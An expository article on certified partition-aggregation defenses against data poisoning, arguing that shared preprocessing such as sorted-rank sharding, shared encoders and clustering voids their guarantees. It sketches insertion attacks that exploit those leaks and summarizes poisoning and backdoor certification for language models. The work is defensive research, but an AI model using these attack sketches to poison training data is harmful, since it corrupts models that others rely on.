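# How shared preprocessing breaks the guarantees of partition-aggregation defenses against data poisoning

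## How a vote over disjoint training sets gives a guarantee

Data poisoning attacks a machine learning system through its training data. A classifier, a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, learns from labelled examples, which developers often gather from users, websites and other sources they cannot check one by one. An attacker who controls some of these examples can make the trained classifier err on inputs of the attacker's choosing. Partition aggregation is a family of defenses that split the training set into disjoint parts, called shards, train a separate classifier on each shard, and return the class that gets the most votes. Each poisoned example lands in one shard and can change only one vote, so a few of them cannot overturn a prediction that won by a wide margin. This argument is a proof, and it holds even against attacks that nobody has invented yet.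 But it requires the classifiers to stay separate, and many ordinary preprocessing steps, such as computing the average brightness of all the images in a dataset, break that separation.

Most defenses against poisoning come without a proof. Some filter out samples that look suspicious, and others change the training procedure so that known attacks no longer work. Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) point out in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* that such heuristics have failed once attackers adapted to them. A certified defense instead gives each prediction a certified radius, which is the number of changes to the training set that provably cannot alter that prediction. If an attacker can make more changes than that, a successful attack may or may not exist.

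### Two models of the attacker

A certified radius is hard to interpret without a definition of what counts as a change. Levine and Feizi (2020) consider two models of the attacker in *Deep Partition Aggregation*.

In the insertion/deletion model, the attacker may add arbitrary samples to the training set and remove existing ones, up to a fixed total. If T is the clean training set and U the poisoned one, the size of the attack is |T ⊖ U|, the number of samples in exactly one of the two sets. Altering a sample's image, label or both counts as two changes, because it amounts to removing the original and inserting a new version.

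In the label-flip model, the inputs are trusted and the attacker may change only the labels of a bounded number of samples, where each flip counts as one change. This fits a project that takes its photographs from a reliable archive and pays strangers to label them. The attacker is much weaker here, so a radius of 100 label flips is a weaker guarantee than a radius of 100 insertions or deletions. Because the inputs are trusted, every classifier may learn from all of them without their labels, as in SS-DPA, the semi-supervised variant that Levine and Feizi propose for this model.

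### The algorithm

Deep Partition Aggregation (DPA) is the standard form of partition aggregation. The defender first chooses a number of shards k and a hash function h, a fixed rule that turns any sample into a whole number. Sample t goes to shard i when h(t) leaves the remainder i on division by k:

$$P_i = \{\, t \in T : h(t) \equiv i \pmod{k} \,\}$$

For images, Levine and Feizi add up the pixel values. Such a crude rule works because it needs neither secrecy nor randomness, but it must depend only on the sample's content. If the defender assigned samples by their position in a file, the first to shard 1, the second to shard 2 and so on, an attacker could insert one sample at the head of the file and push every later sample into the next shard, changing all k shards. With a content hash, the other samples stay where they were. An attacker who knows h can still direct poisoned samples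 to particular shards, but the theorem already allows for the worst possible choice of shards.

The defender then trains k base classifiers, one per shard, all with the same learning algorithm f. The class that the i-th base classifier assigns to a test input x is

$$f_i(x) = f(P_i, x)$$

Here f must be a deterministic function of the set of samples in the shard, so Levine and Feizi sort each shard and fix the random seed before training.

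To classify x, the defender runs all k base classifiers and counts the number n_c(x) that chose each class c. DPA returns the class with the highest count. If two classes tie, it returns the one with the smaller index. The tie-breaking rule must be fixed because breaking ties at random could change the prediction even without an attack.

### The theorem and its proof

Let c be the class that DPA returns for x after training on T. Levine and Feizi define the certified radius as

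$$\bar\rho(x) = \left\lfloor \frac{n_c(x) - \max_{c' \neq c}\left(n_{c'}(x) + \mathbb{1}_{c' < c}\right)}{2} \right\rfloor$$

The term 𝟙 with the subscript c′ < c is 1 if the rival class c′ has the smaller index, and so would win a tie, and 0 otherwise. The brackets round down, so apart from the tie correction, the radius is half the margin between the winner and the runner-up, rounded down. The theorem is that for every poisoned training set U with |T ⊖ U| ≤ ρ̄(x), DPA trained on U still returns c for x.

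The proof is short. Write P_i^T and P_i^U for shard i of the clean and of the poisoned set, and f_i^T and f_i^U for the classifiers trained on them. A sample's shard depends on that sample alone, so shard i differs between the two sets only if some inserted or deleted sample hashes to i. Each such sample hashes to exactly one shard. At most ρ̄(x) shards therefore differ. Now comes the line on which everything else rests:

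$$P_i^T = P_i^U \;\Longrightarrow\; f_i^T(x) = f_i^U(x)$$

If the shard is unchanged, the base classifier is unchanged. It follows that at most ρ̄(x) base classifiers vote differently, and that the count of any class moves by at most ρ̄(x). In the worst case the winner c loses that many votes and a rival c′ gains that many, which closes the gap by 2ρ̄(x). The winner survives if

$$n_c \;\ge\; n_{c'} + 2\bar\rho(x) + \mathbb{1}_{c' < c}$$

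for every rival c′, and the definition of ρ̄(x) ensures exactly this.

The displayed implication follows directly from Levine and Feizi's definition of the base classifier as a function f(P_i, x), because equal arguments give equal results. In practice, a trained model depends on everything that the training and prediction code read, which includes the shard and any constants, vocabularies or feature extractors that the code loaded. If someone computed one of these extra inputs from the full dataset, an attacker can change f_i while leaving every sample in shard i untouched. The number of poisoned samples then no longer limits the number of changed votes, and the rest of the proof fails. Under the isolation condition that the proof requires, a base classifier depends only on its own shard and on things the attacker can't change. The proof doesn't cover a pipeline that violates this condition,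 but whether anyone can mount a working attack on that pipeline is an empirical question.

Only the data the attacker can change has to be split among the base classifiers. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (Gosch, Chen and colleagues, 2026) restates the theorem for a dataset that contains both objects the defender knows to be clean and objects the attacker may have poisoned. Every base classifier gets all of the clean objects plus its own share of the others, and the hash function may also use the clean objects. The same proof still works. Sharing is therefore harmless as long as everything that goes into the shared part is trusted, so a pipeline that is sound under label flips may be unsound under insertions.

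### A vote of 150 to 100

If there are k = 250 shards, and 150 base classifiers vote "cat" on a test image while 100 vote "dog", the radius is (150 − 100)/2 = 25. No tie correction applies because "cat" has the smaller class index.

The attacker's best plan is to put one poisoned sample into each of 25 shards whose classifiers voted "cat", aiming to switch those votes to "dog". If all 25 switch, the count is 125 to 125, and the tie goes to "cat" because it has the smaller index. A 26th poisoned sample could make the count 124 to 126 and change the prediction. If "dog" had the smaller index, it would win the tie, and the radius would be (150 − 101)/2 = 24.5, rounded down to 24. If the attacker alters existing images instead of inserting new ones, the radius of 25 covers only 12 alterations, because each one counts as a removal and an insertion and may affect two shards.

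The calculation assumes the worst case, in which a single bad sample can make a base classifier predict any class. A real network trained on a few hundred images will often predict the same class despite one bad sample, so changing this prediction may take far more than 25 samples, but it cannot take fewer.

### Certified accuracy and the number of shards

A certified radius applies to one test input. Levine and Feizi evaluate a whole classifier by its certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the ensemble classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least a given size. At size zero this is ordinary accuracy, and it never rises as the size grows. The median certified radius is the attack size at which certified accuracy is 50%. Under both measures, the attacker can use a different poisoned training set against each test input, with the full attack size available each time, so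 neither describes a single attack on all the inputs at once.

Since the radius is at most half the number of votes, k classifiers can never certify more than k/2 changes. That argues for many shards. But each sample trains only one classifier, so more shards mean less data for each. Levine and Feizi measured the effect on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, under the insertion/deletion model:

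| Shards (k) | Images per shard (average) | Largest possible radius | Accuracy of one base classifier | Accuracy of the vote | Median certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,000 | 25 | 56.39% | 70.16% | 9 |
| 250 | 200 | 125 | 35.17% | 55.65% | 5 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 500 | 23.20% | 44.52% | none |

Going from 50 shards to 250 raised the largest possible radius fivefold but lowered the median radius from 9 to 5, because the winning margin shrank. A radius of 9 with 50 voters needs a lead of about 18 votes, more than a third of the ensemble, while a radius of 5 with 250 voters needs a lead of about 10, or 4%. Classifiers trained on 200 photographs each are wrong most of the time, so their votes scatter, and the lead as a share of the votes shrinks faster than the number of voters grows. With 1,000 shards, the vote is right on fewer than half the test images, so there is no median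 radius. Still, only the larger ensembles can certify any image beyond 25 changes, so a defender who cares about the easiest inputs might prefer them.

By contrast, on MNIST, an easier task with 60,000 handwritten digits, increasing the number of shards from 1,200 to 3,000 raised the median radius from 448 to 509. The accuracy of a single base classifier fell from 76.97% to 49.54%, but the vote still reached 93.36%.

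Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, generalized this dependence on data. They conjectured that if the most data-efficient learning algorithm needs n clean samples to get a prediction right, then no defense on a training set of N samples can tolerate more than a constant multiple of N/n poisoned ones. They proved this for several simplified problems, including classes that follow Gaussian distributions, but it remains unproven in general. If it is true, DPA comes within a constant factor of the best possible defense, provided that its base classifiers use data efficiently. In their experiments, stronger data augmentation (training on randomly distorted copies of the images) let CIFAR-10 base classifiers reach the same accuracy with half the data. DPA could then use more shards and tolerate attacks roughly twice as large at a similar certified accuracy.

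### Certified defenses in 2026

Voting is still the main way to get provable robustness against poisoning. Gosch and colleagues describe partition-and-aggregate schemes as the state of the art for images, and Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, call ensembles trained on partitions or random samples of the data the most popular strategy. Successors to DPA include Finite Aggregation, which lets the training sets overlap in a structured way, and Run-off Election, which adds a second stage of voting (Wang and Feizi, 2023, *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*).

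In a backdoor attack, the attacker plants a trigger pattern in the training data and then shows it to the finished model. Wang and Feizi note that DPA's guarantee extends to these attacks, assuming the trigger would not fool a model trained without poisoned data. Rose and Oprea certify against changes to the training set and the test input together. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) does too, and in experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10 it combines DPA with random noise on the test input.

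The benefit of using many shards is also in question. Rather than assume that one bad label always changes a classifier's vote, Mohgaonkar and colleagues compute how many flips each classifier can withstand. On CIFAR-10 under the label-flip model, they certified a median of 219 flips with 10 shards, against 173 with 1,000. The result applies to infinitely wide networks with strong regularization and does not cover insertions. When labels are scarce, using many shards can greatly reduce accuracy. On Cora-ML, a small graph dataset, Gosch and colleagues found that 80 shards cut accuracy to about 40%, from almost 79% for a single model.

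The newest applications are to language models. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, split 50,000 examples of software agents calling external tools into 500 shards and fine-tuned a copy of a small language model on each. For the median test case, an attacker would have to poison at least 249 examples, 0.5% of the data, to make the ensemble issue a different valid call. The ensemble picked the right tool 67% of the time, against 40% for the model without fine-tuning. But on a single graphics processor, the ensemble took 150 seconds to answer instead of 0.3, and Ghitu and Wicker consider this delay an open problem.

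They also trained 20-shard ensembles on human preference data and poisoned 10% of it, far more than the ten changes that 20 votes could certify against. In the setting where the undefended model did worst, the attack succeeded 48.9% of the time against that model and 5.73% of the time against the ensemble. So voting can help even when the poisoning far exceeds what the certificate covers. The certificate applies only to poisoning of the fine-tuning data. All the copies start from the same pretrained weights, so it holds only if those weights are trusted.

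## What one shared step does to the certified radius

Most training pipelines compute something from the whole dataset before they train a single classifier, such as an average brightness or a vocabulary. Write s(T) for the output of such a shared step on the training set T. The class that the i-th base classifier assigns to a test input x is then

$$f_i(x) = f(P_i,\, s(T),\, x)$$

An unchanged shard no longer implies an unchanged classifier. The line on which the proof of Levine and Feizi rests needs an extra condition:

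$$P_i^T = P_i^U \;\text{ and }\; s(T) = s(U) \;\Longrightarrow\; f_i^T(x) = f_i^U(x)$$

One inserted sample that alters s may therefore alter all k classifiers, and the defender gets no warning. The certified radius depends only on the vote counts, so a vote of 150 to 100 gives a radius of 25 whether or not the proof applies.

### Counting the classifiers that one sample can change

The reach is the largest number of base classifiers that one poisoned sample can change, through its own shard or a shared step, and the remaining certified radius depends on it. In DPA with no shared step, the reach is one.

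A poisoned example can still change only one vote if s depends only on trusted data. For example, a project might subtract an average brightness computed years ago on photographs the attacker could never alter. Then s(T) = s(U) for every attack the threat model allows, so the certified radius still holds.

Now suppose that the defender stores 250 shards in 50 files of five shards each, and that the code computes one average brightness per file. A poisoned image can shift the average for its own file and so change five classifiers. In general, if one sample can change at most d classifiers, r samples can change at most dr of them, and the gap between the winner and a rival closes by at most 2dr votes. The certified radius is therefore

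$$\left\lfloor \frac{\bar\rho(x)}{d} \right\rfloor$$

where ρ̄(x) is the radius that the vote alone would give. With d = 5, the 150-to-100 vote keeps a radius of 5 instead of 25. Five poisoned images in five different files could switch 25 votes and produce a tie at 125, which "cat" wins. A sixth could make the count 120 to 130. If the attacker alters existing images instead of inserting new ones, the guarantee covers two alterations, down from 12.

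The bound of d must hold for every dataset the attacker can produce, not only the clean one. An attack with r samples is a chain of r single changes, and the bound of dr on the total number of affected classifiers relies on each change affecting at most d of them.

If the code computes a single average over all the images, the reach d is 250, and the 150-to-100 vote's radius of 25 rounds down to zero after division by 250. Even a unanimous vote has a radius of only 125, which also rounds down to zero. Any reach above k/2 reduces every certified radius to zero, and for the 150-to-100 vote a reach of 26 is enough.

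### The generalized theorem

Gosch and colleagues proved a theorem that covers these cases together. It applies to the mixed datasets described earlier, in which every classifier gets all of the objects known to be clean and its own share of those the attacker may have poisoned. Let δ(D, D̃) be whatever distance between the clean dataset D and a poisoned version D̃ suits the data, such as the number of flipped labels, and let d_h be the largest number of shards that a change of size one can affect under the hash function h. The prediction for x stays the same for every poisoned dataset D̃ that satisfies

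$$d_h \cdot \delta(D, \tilde D) \;\le\; \bar\rho(x)$$

With d_h = 1 and the symmetric difference as the distance, this is the original DPA theorem.

Their own application is to graphs, where the attacker may flip node labels and add or remove edges. Each label and each edge goes to exactly one shard, so d_h = 1. To certify against both kinds of poisoning at once, they split the labels and the edges into the same number of shards. If a defender instead made 250 edge shards and only 50 label shards, each label shard would have to serve several classifiers (five, if the shards were spread evenly), and d_h would rise accordingly.

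The proof uses d_h only to show that an attack of size r changes at most d_h·r classifiers. It doesn't matter how a poisoned object affects those classifiers, whether through a label copied into five shards or an image that shifts an average used by five classifiers. A defender who knows how many classifiers one poisoned object can affect through a shared step can therefore use that number in place of d_h.

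Dividing by the reach gives a safe but often pessimistic radius, because it assumes that every classifier the attacker reaches had voted for the winner. Suppose that in each of the 50 files, three classifiers voted "cat" and two voted "dog". A poisoned image can then switch only three votes, which closes the gap by six instead of ten. After eight poisoned images the count is 126 to 124, and "cat" still wins. The radius is therefore 8, which the defender can prove by looking up which classifiers share a file.

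That calculation is easy because the files don't overlap. When they overlap, the attacker's best plan is to choose blocks of data that together affect enough classifiers, which is a version of the partial set cover problem. *Reducing Certified Regression to Certified Classification for General Poisoning Attacks* (2022) proves that, for ensembles that predict numbers instead of classes, finding the exact radius in this case is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every large case in reasonable time. The paper bounds the radius with an integer program instead. The same difficulty arises when a defender splits the features of each sample, such as its pixels, instead of the samples themselves. In *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks* (2023), one altered feature affects the vote of every classifier that uses it.

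### Finite Aggregation, a reach chosen on purpose

Letting each sample affect more classifiers need not weaken a defense if the defender plans for it. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*, use every sample to train d classifiers instead of one. They split the training set into kd parts with a hash function and train kd classifiers, each on d of these parts. Each classifier still trains on about 1/k of the data, as in DPA, but there are d times as many classifiers.

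The additional classifiers offset the fact that each sample can affect more of them. With k = 250 and d = 5 there are 1,250 classifiers. If they vote in the same proportions as before, the count is 750 to 500, which gives a vote radius of 125. Dividing by 5 gives a certified radius of 25, as before. One sample can change five of the 1,250 classifiers, or 0.4% of the ensemble, the same share as in DPA. In the example with the files, one image could change five of 250 classifiers, or 2%.

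Finite Aggregation does better than break even because the defender knows which d classifiers use each part. A classifier that voted for the winner c can cost the winner two votes of margin by switching to the rival c′, a classifier that voted for some third class can cost one, and a classifier that already voted for c′ can cost nothing. Let v_c be the share of all the classifiers that voted for c, and v_{c|j} the share among the d classifiers that use part j. The prediction survives r insertions or deletions if, for every rival c′,

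$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j \in J_r}\left(1 + v_{c|j} - v_{c'|j}\right) \;\le\; v_c - v_{c'} - \frac{\mathbb{1}_{c'<c}}{kd}$$

where J_r contains the r parts for which the term in brackets is largest. That term is never more than 2, and DPA in effect sets it to 2 every time. So as long as the vote shares stay the same, the certificate can't be worse than DPA's. If the five classifiers behind every part were split three to two, the term would be 1.2 throughout and the radius for the vote of 750 to 500 would be 41.

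Wang and colleagues illustrate the gain with a small vote. Six DPA classifiers give three votes to "cat" and one each to "dog", "deer" and "bird". A single poisoned sample can change one "cat" vote to "dog", which ties the two classes at two votes each. With d = 2 there are twelve classifiers, and the same proportions give six votes to "cat" and two to each of the others. If the two classifiers that share a part always voted differently, one poisoned sample could take at most one vote from "cat" and add two to "dog", so "cat" would still lead by five to four.

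On real data the gains were modest:

| Dataset | k | Changes to the training set | DPA | Finite Aggregation, d = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 300 | 77.12% | 80.17% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 10 | 46.44% | 50.31% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 100 | 15 | 30.19% | 34.96% |

The percentages are certified accuracies for the given number of changes. Base classifier accuracy hardly changed (from 56.15% to 56.27% on CIFAR-10 with k = 50), which supports the assumption that vote shares stay the same. Small values of d sometimes gave slightly worse results than DPA. The main drawback is the extra computation, because d = 32 requires training 32 times as many networks, or 1,600 instead of 50 for the CIFAR-10 row.

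An accidental leak through shared preprocessing lets a sample influence more classifiers, but the number of classifiers voting stays the same. Unless the defender has traced the leak, nobody knows which classifiers a given sample can change.

### Shared steps that small attacks cannot move

Some shared steps use data the attacker can change and still give the same output after a small attack. Suppose a script resizes every image in a dataset to the most common size, and 25,010 images are 32 pixels wide while 24,990 are 64 pixels wide. Each insertion or deletion narrows the gap of 20 by at most one, so after any 19 changes the smaller size is still the most common and the script still resizes every image to it.

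Suppose, then, that s(T) = s(U) for every U with |T ⊖ U| ≤ r. Take an attack no larger than r and no larger than the vote radius ρ̄(x). Because it is within r, the shared step gives the same output, and an unchanged shard again implies an unchanged classifier. The rest of the proof then applies word for word, and because the attack is within ρ̄(x), too few votes change to alter the outcome. The certified radius is therefore

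$$\min\left(r,\ \bar\rho(x)\right)$$

Levine and Feizi do not state this guarantee, but it follows from their proof. In the example, the radius for the 150-to-100 vote falls from 25 to 19, while a test image with a vote radius of 5 keeps that radius. The value of r is a property of the dataset, so the same cap applies to every test image. If the shared step computes an average, for instance, r is usually 0, because almost any inserted image changes the average slightly.

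The defender has to compute r on the available dataset, which may already contain poison. If the clean dataset differs from this one by at most r samples, s gives the same output on both, because no change of up to r samples alters that output.

### Assigning shards by sorted rank

A shared step can be as small as the rule that assigns samples to shards. For SS-DPA, their defense against label flips, Levine and Feizi sort the images by pixel values and assign them to shards in turn, instead of using a hash function. An image's shard depends on how many images sort before it, so this rule uses the whole dataset.

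Take six samples with the values 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12, and three shards:

| Training set | Shard 1 | Shard 2 | Shard 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 2, 8 | 4, 10 | 6, 12 |
| After inserting 5 | 2, 6, 12 | 4, 8 | 5, 10 |
| After inserting 1 | 1, 6, 12 | 2, 8 | 4, 10 |
| After inserting 13 | 2, 8, 13 | 4, 10 | 6, 12 |

Inserting 5 moves 6, 8, 10 and 12 each to the next shard, which changes all three original shards. Inserting 13 changes only one shard because no values come after it.

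Inserting 1 moves every sample to a different shard number, but the sets {2, 8} and {4, 10} stay intact, and {6, 12} only gains the new sample. If a classifier depended only on the set of samples in its shard, at most one vote could change. But Levine and Feizi use the shard number as the random seed for training. The classifier for {2, 8} would now train with seed 2 instead of seed 1, which may give a different model, so even rotating the shard numbers can change every classifier. Using one seed for all shards would prevent this, but it would not help against the insertion of 5.

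Reach is defined by the worst sample, so here it is all three classifiers, and the certified radius under insertions and deletions is zero. The same holds at full size, with 50,000 images in 250 shards. One new image that sorts into the middle moves each of the about 25,000 images after it to the next shard, which replaces about half of the 200 images in every shard. The attacker can easily choose where the new image lands, because the images are sorted by their first pixel, then their second, and so on.

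The rule is sound under label flips because the attacker can't add, remove or alter images, so the sorted order stays fixed and a flipped label changes only one shard. Sorting also keeps the shard sizes within one image of each other. Hashing makes some shards larger than others, and a classifier with too few images loses more accuracy than one with the same number of extra images gains, because each additional image helps less than the one before.

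Levine and Feizi compared sorting and hashing for SS-DPA in nine settings across MNIST, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB. Sorting gave more accurate base classifiers in eight of the nine and never lowered the median certified radius. On MNIST with 3,000 shards, where each shard has only 20 images on average, sorting raised the median from 606 label flips to 645. On CIFAR-10 it raised the median from 387 to 392 with 1,000 shards and did not change it with 50 or 250. Hashing would have been equally valid, since their hash function ignores the label. Its median radius was sometimes slightly smaller, but it stays safe if someone later reuses the code on images from untrusted sources.

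### A void proof and a working attack

When the certified radius is zero, the theorem guarantees nothing, but one poisoned sample may still be unable to change the prediction. To reverse the 150-to-100 vote through the average brightness, an attacker would have to make at least 26 classifiers switch from "cat" to "dog". Every classifier uses that average in the same way, and one image among 50,000 barely changes it. All 250 models may change slightly and still cast the same votes.

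Gosch and colleagues tried a poisoning attack on their own 800-shard edge ensembles, which have no such leak. They reused altered edges that another attack had optimized against a single network, and the ensemble's accuracy barely changed. This result is weak evidence of safety because the attack did not account for the vote. A stronger attack would have to optimize the poison through the data splitting and the training of hundreds of networks, which Gosch and colleagues consider an open problem.

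A brief search of arXiv found no end-to-end attack in which poisoned samples change the output of a shared step and thereby overturn the vote. Strong attacks on these ensembles are scarce even without a leak, so the lack of one here is weak evidence that leaks are harmless.

Work on a related problem shows how a defense may still work in practice when its proof no longer applies. *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility* (2026) concerns language models that repeat sensitive examples from their training data. Its guarantee requires that, for each sensitive example, at least one of the combined models never trained on it or on an equivalent. The paper cites experiments by Abad and colleagues in which algorithms of this type kept a comparable level of protection when up to 33% of the data overlapped. But these experiments measured protection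 only on particular datasets, and a poisoner can choose the samples that do the most harm.

For sorted-rank assignment under insertions, a rough calculation suggests that an attack would be feasible against narrow votes. Inserting one image in the middle of the order gives each classifier a largely new mix of images. The attacker can't control how the new classifiers vote, but can try many insertions in private and use one that works. Because the proof requires deterministic training, anyone with a copy of the data and the code can reproduce the result of each insertion exactly.

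If each retrained classifier votes independently, with the same probabilities as before, "cat" would lose the 150-to-100 vote in roughly one try out of 2,000. It would lose a 130-to-120 vote, which has a vote radius of 5, in about one try out of four. One try with 250 shards takes about two and a half hours on a single graphics processor, based on the training times that Levine and Feizi report for CIFAR-10. With a content hash instead of sorting, no single insertion could overturn either vote.

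## Features learned from the whole dataset

Besides its rule for assigning shards by sorted rank, SS-DPA has a much larger shared step. It trains one neural network on all the training images, and every base classifier uses that network's output. This is safe and very useful when the attacker can only flip labels. But if the attacker can insert samples, the shared network raises the reach to k, so every certified radius falls to zero.

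The network is trained by self-supervised learning, which uses unlabelled inputs and derives the training targets from the inputs themselves. RotNet, for example, rotates each image and trains the network to predict the rotation. Contrastive methods such as SimCLR make two randomly distorted copies of each image and train the network to give copies of the same image similar outputs and copies of different images dissimilar outputs. The result is an encoder, a network that turns an image into a list of numbers called features. Images of the same kind end up with similar features, so a small classifier can learn to tell the kinds apart using a few labelled examples.

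For image i, whose two copies have the features z_i and z_i′, SimCLR minimizes

$$L_i = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_i')/\tau)}{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_i')/\tau) + \sum_{j \neq i} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_j)/\tau)}$$

Here sim is the cosine similarity of two lists of features, τ is a constant that sets how strongly the loss penalizes similar features for different images, and the sum runs over the other images in the same training batch. Each image therefore affects the loss of the others in its batch, and all images update the same weights, so a poisoned image can affect the features of every image in the dataset.

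### One encoder under many small classifiers

Levine and Feizi define the base classifier of SS-DPA as

$$f_i(x) = f(\mathrm{samples}(T),\, P_i,\, x)$$

where samples(T) is the set of all training images without their labels, and P_i is shard i with its labels. In principle, f could be any algorithm that learns from labelled and unlabelled data together. Most of these go through all the images while they learn the labels, so the total cost would grow with the number of shards. Levine and Feizi instead train one encoder on all the images, once, and then train a small classifier on the features of each shard's labelled images. They used RotNet for MNIST and SimCLR for CIFAR-10 and GTSRB. On top of SimCLR the small classifiers are linear, meaning that each one computes a weighted sum of the features for every class and picks the class with the highest sum.

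The proof for label flips rests on one equation. If the attacker changes only labels, then

$$\mathrm{samples}(T) = \mathrm{samples}(U)$$

The encoder therefore trains on the same images as before. Levine and Feizi also fix the image order and the random seed, so the same images produce the same encoder. A flipped label then changes only the classifier whose shard contains it, and the rest of DPA's proof applies.

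Inserting a single image or changing one pixel of an existing image breaks the equation. The encoder changes, so all k classifiers receive different features, including those whose shards the attacker never touched. The new image's label doesn't affect the encoder, so checking every label by hand doesn't prevent this.

### What the shared encoder adds on CIFAR-10

Levine and Feizi ran both methods on CIFAR-10 with the same numbers of shards:

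| Shards (k) | Base accuracy, DPA | Base accuracy, SS-DPA | Median radius, DPA (insertions or deletions) | Median radius, SS-DPA (label flips) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 56.39% | 89.06% | 9 | 25 |
| 250 | 35.17% | 86.25% | 5 | 124 |
| 1,000 | 23.20% | 75.83% | none | 392 |

With 1,000 shards, each classifier has 50 labelled images, about five per class, and classifies three in four test images correctly. Their combined vote is correct on 89.02%. With 50 and 250 shards, the median radius is at or just below its maximum of k/2, where k is the number of shards, because the classifiers agree almost unanimously on at least half the test images.

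The last two columns count different attacks, but they can be compared under label flips. DPA's hash function ignores the label, so a DPA radius of 5 also covers 5 flips. For the median image at k = 250, DPA certifies 5 label flips and SS-DPA certifies 124. Against insertions, DPA still certifies 5 and SS-DPA certifies none.

Sharing accounts for only part of the gain. SS-DPA's encoder was a ResNet-18, a larger and more modern network than the one Levine and Feizi trained on each shard for DPA. On MNIST they used the same architecture for both, and the gain was smaller. With 3,000 shards, base accuracy rose from 49.54% to 57.65% and the median radius rose by 136, from 509 to 645. Sorting instead of hashing accounted for 39 of that 136.

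### Two shared cluster centres

Levine and Feizi also tried an extreme case with one labelled image per shard. The task was to tell handwritten 1s from 7s, and MNIST has 13,007 training images of these two digits, so they made 13,007 shards. The shared step is 2-means clustering, which chooses two centres to minimise the total squared distance from each image to its nearest centre. Each image belongs to the cluster of its nearest centre. A shard's classifier returns its training image's label if the test image is in the same cluster, and the other label otherwise.

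This simple method classified 95.5% of the test images correctly, each with a certified radius of 5,952 label flips, or 45.8% of the training labels. That radius implies a vote of 12,456 to 551. The radius is the same for every test image because all images in one cluster get identical votes, and images in the other cluster get the same votes with the labels swapped.

But each classifier's vote also depends on which cluster the test image belongs to, and that depends on both centres. Suppose each image is a single number, with the 1s at 1, 2 and 3 and the 7s at 7, 8 and 9. The centres are 2 and 8. A test image at 5.5 is closer to 8, so all six classifiers vote "7", and the prediction survives two label flips. Now the attacker inserts a point at 14 and labels it "7". The second centre moves to 9.5, and the test image is now closer to 2. All six classifiers switch to "1", and the new classifier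 also votes "1".

With real images, a single insertion has a much smaller effect. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, no two images of 784 pixels are more than 28 apart, so one image can move the centre of a cluster of 6,500 by at most about 0.004. Only test images almost equally far from two centres would switch clusters.

A larger attack could move one of the two centres away from the digits. Suppose the digit centres are a distance d apart and the attacker inserts n nearly identical images at a distance D from the average digit. Separating the 1s from the 7s reduces the total squared distance by about 3,250d², and separating the poisoned images from the digits reduces it by about nD². If D is 4d, the second reduction is larger once n exceeds about 200. The best clustering then puts one centre on the poisoned images and the other in the middle of all the digits, so every test digit gets the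 same label and about half the predictions are wrong. This rough calculation assumes that the clustering algorithm finds the best pair of centres. But the attack needs only about 1.5% as many images as the training set holds, whereas the certificate covers flips of 45.8% of the labels.

Researchers have paid little attention to attacks of this kind. *Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering* (2026) points out that most poisoning studies of self-supervised learning measure classification or object detection, and few look at how poisoning changes clusters.

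### Label-only guarantees from 2020 to 2026

The idea of combining untouched images with a guarantee for labels comes from Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*. Their method flips every training label at random with probability q, trains a classifier on the result, and asks which class would win most often over all possible random flips. For two classes, if the winner's probability is p, a simple form of their guarantee covers an attack of r label flips as long as

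$$2r\,(1-2q)\,\ln\frac{1-q}{q} \;\le\; \ln\frac{1}{4p(1-p)}$$

With q = 0.12, covering 100 flips requires the losing class to have a probability below about 10⁻¹³², which no amount of sampling could confirm. So Rosenfeld and colleagues restrict the classifier to a linear one and bound the probability algebraically. A linear least-squares classifier computes its score for a test image as a weighted sum of the training labels, αᵀy, with the weights

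$$\alpha = X(X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1} h(x)^\top$$

where h is the encoder, X holds the features of all the training images and λ is a regularization constant. The weights don't depend on the labels. A linear classifier is too weak for raw photographs, so they trained SimCLR on the CIFAR-10 images and used its features. They reached a median of 175 certified label flips, less than half of what SS-DPA later certified.

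They also suggest that their method protects against attacks that alter images but not labels, since both kinds of attack leave an image mismatched with its label. The formula doesn't support this, because XᵀX is computed from every training image. Altering one image changes the weights on all the labels, while flipping a label changes only one term of the sum. If the encoder also trained on the altered image, all the features change too.

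The guarantee has a smaller gap even when the attacker can only flip labels. It assumes a fixed λ, but Rosenfeld and colleagues set λ with a formula that includes the errors of a fit to the training labels, which the attacker can change. A few flips would hardly change λ, but the proof requires a value chosen without the labels.

The newest label certificates still rely on the same encoders. Mohgaonkar and colleagues, whose ensembles of 10 shards outperformed those of 1,000, took their RotNet and SimCLR encoders from Levine and Feizi. Like them, they treat the unlabelled images as trustworthy. For each shard i and class c, they compute how many labels in the shard an attacker must flip before classifier i votes for c. They then look for the combination of changed votes that overturns the majority with the fewest flips, a form of the knapsack problem that can be solved quickly at this size.

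Suppose that six of ten classifiers vote "cat" and four vote "dog", and that ties go to "cat". The ordinary radius is 1, because changing two votes from "cat" to "dog" makes "dog" win. But if the two classifiers that are easiest to switch require 30 and 35 flips, the attacker needs 65 flips and the true radius is 64.

Mohgaonkar and colleagues calculate the number of flips for each classifier using the fact that an infinitely wide network behaves like a much simpler model, which compares the test image with each training image. With two classes and strong regularization, the prediction is the sign of a sum over the training labels, each weighted by the similarity of its image to the test image. The attacker's best plan is to flip the labels with the largest contributions first. The similarities are all computed from the encoder's features, so one inserted image can change every term in the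 sum.

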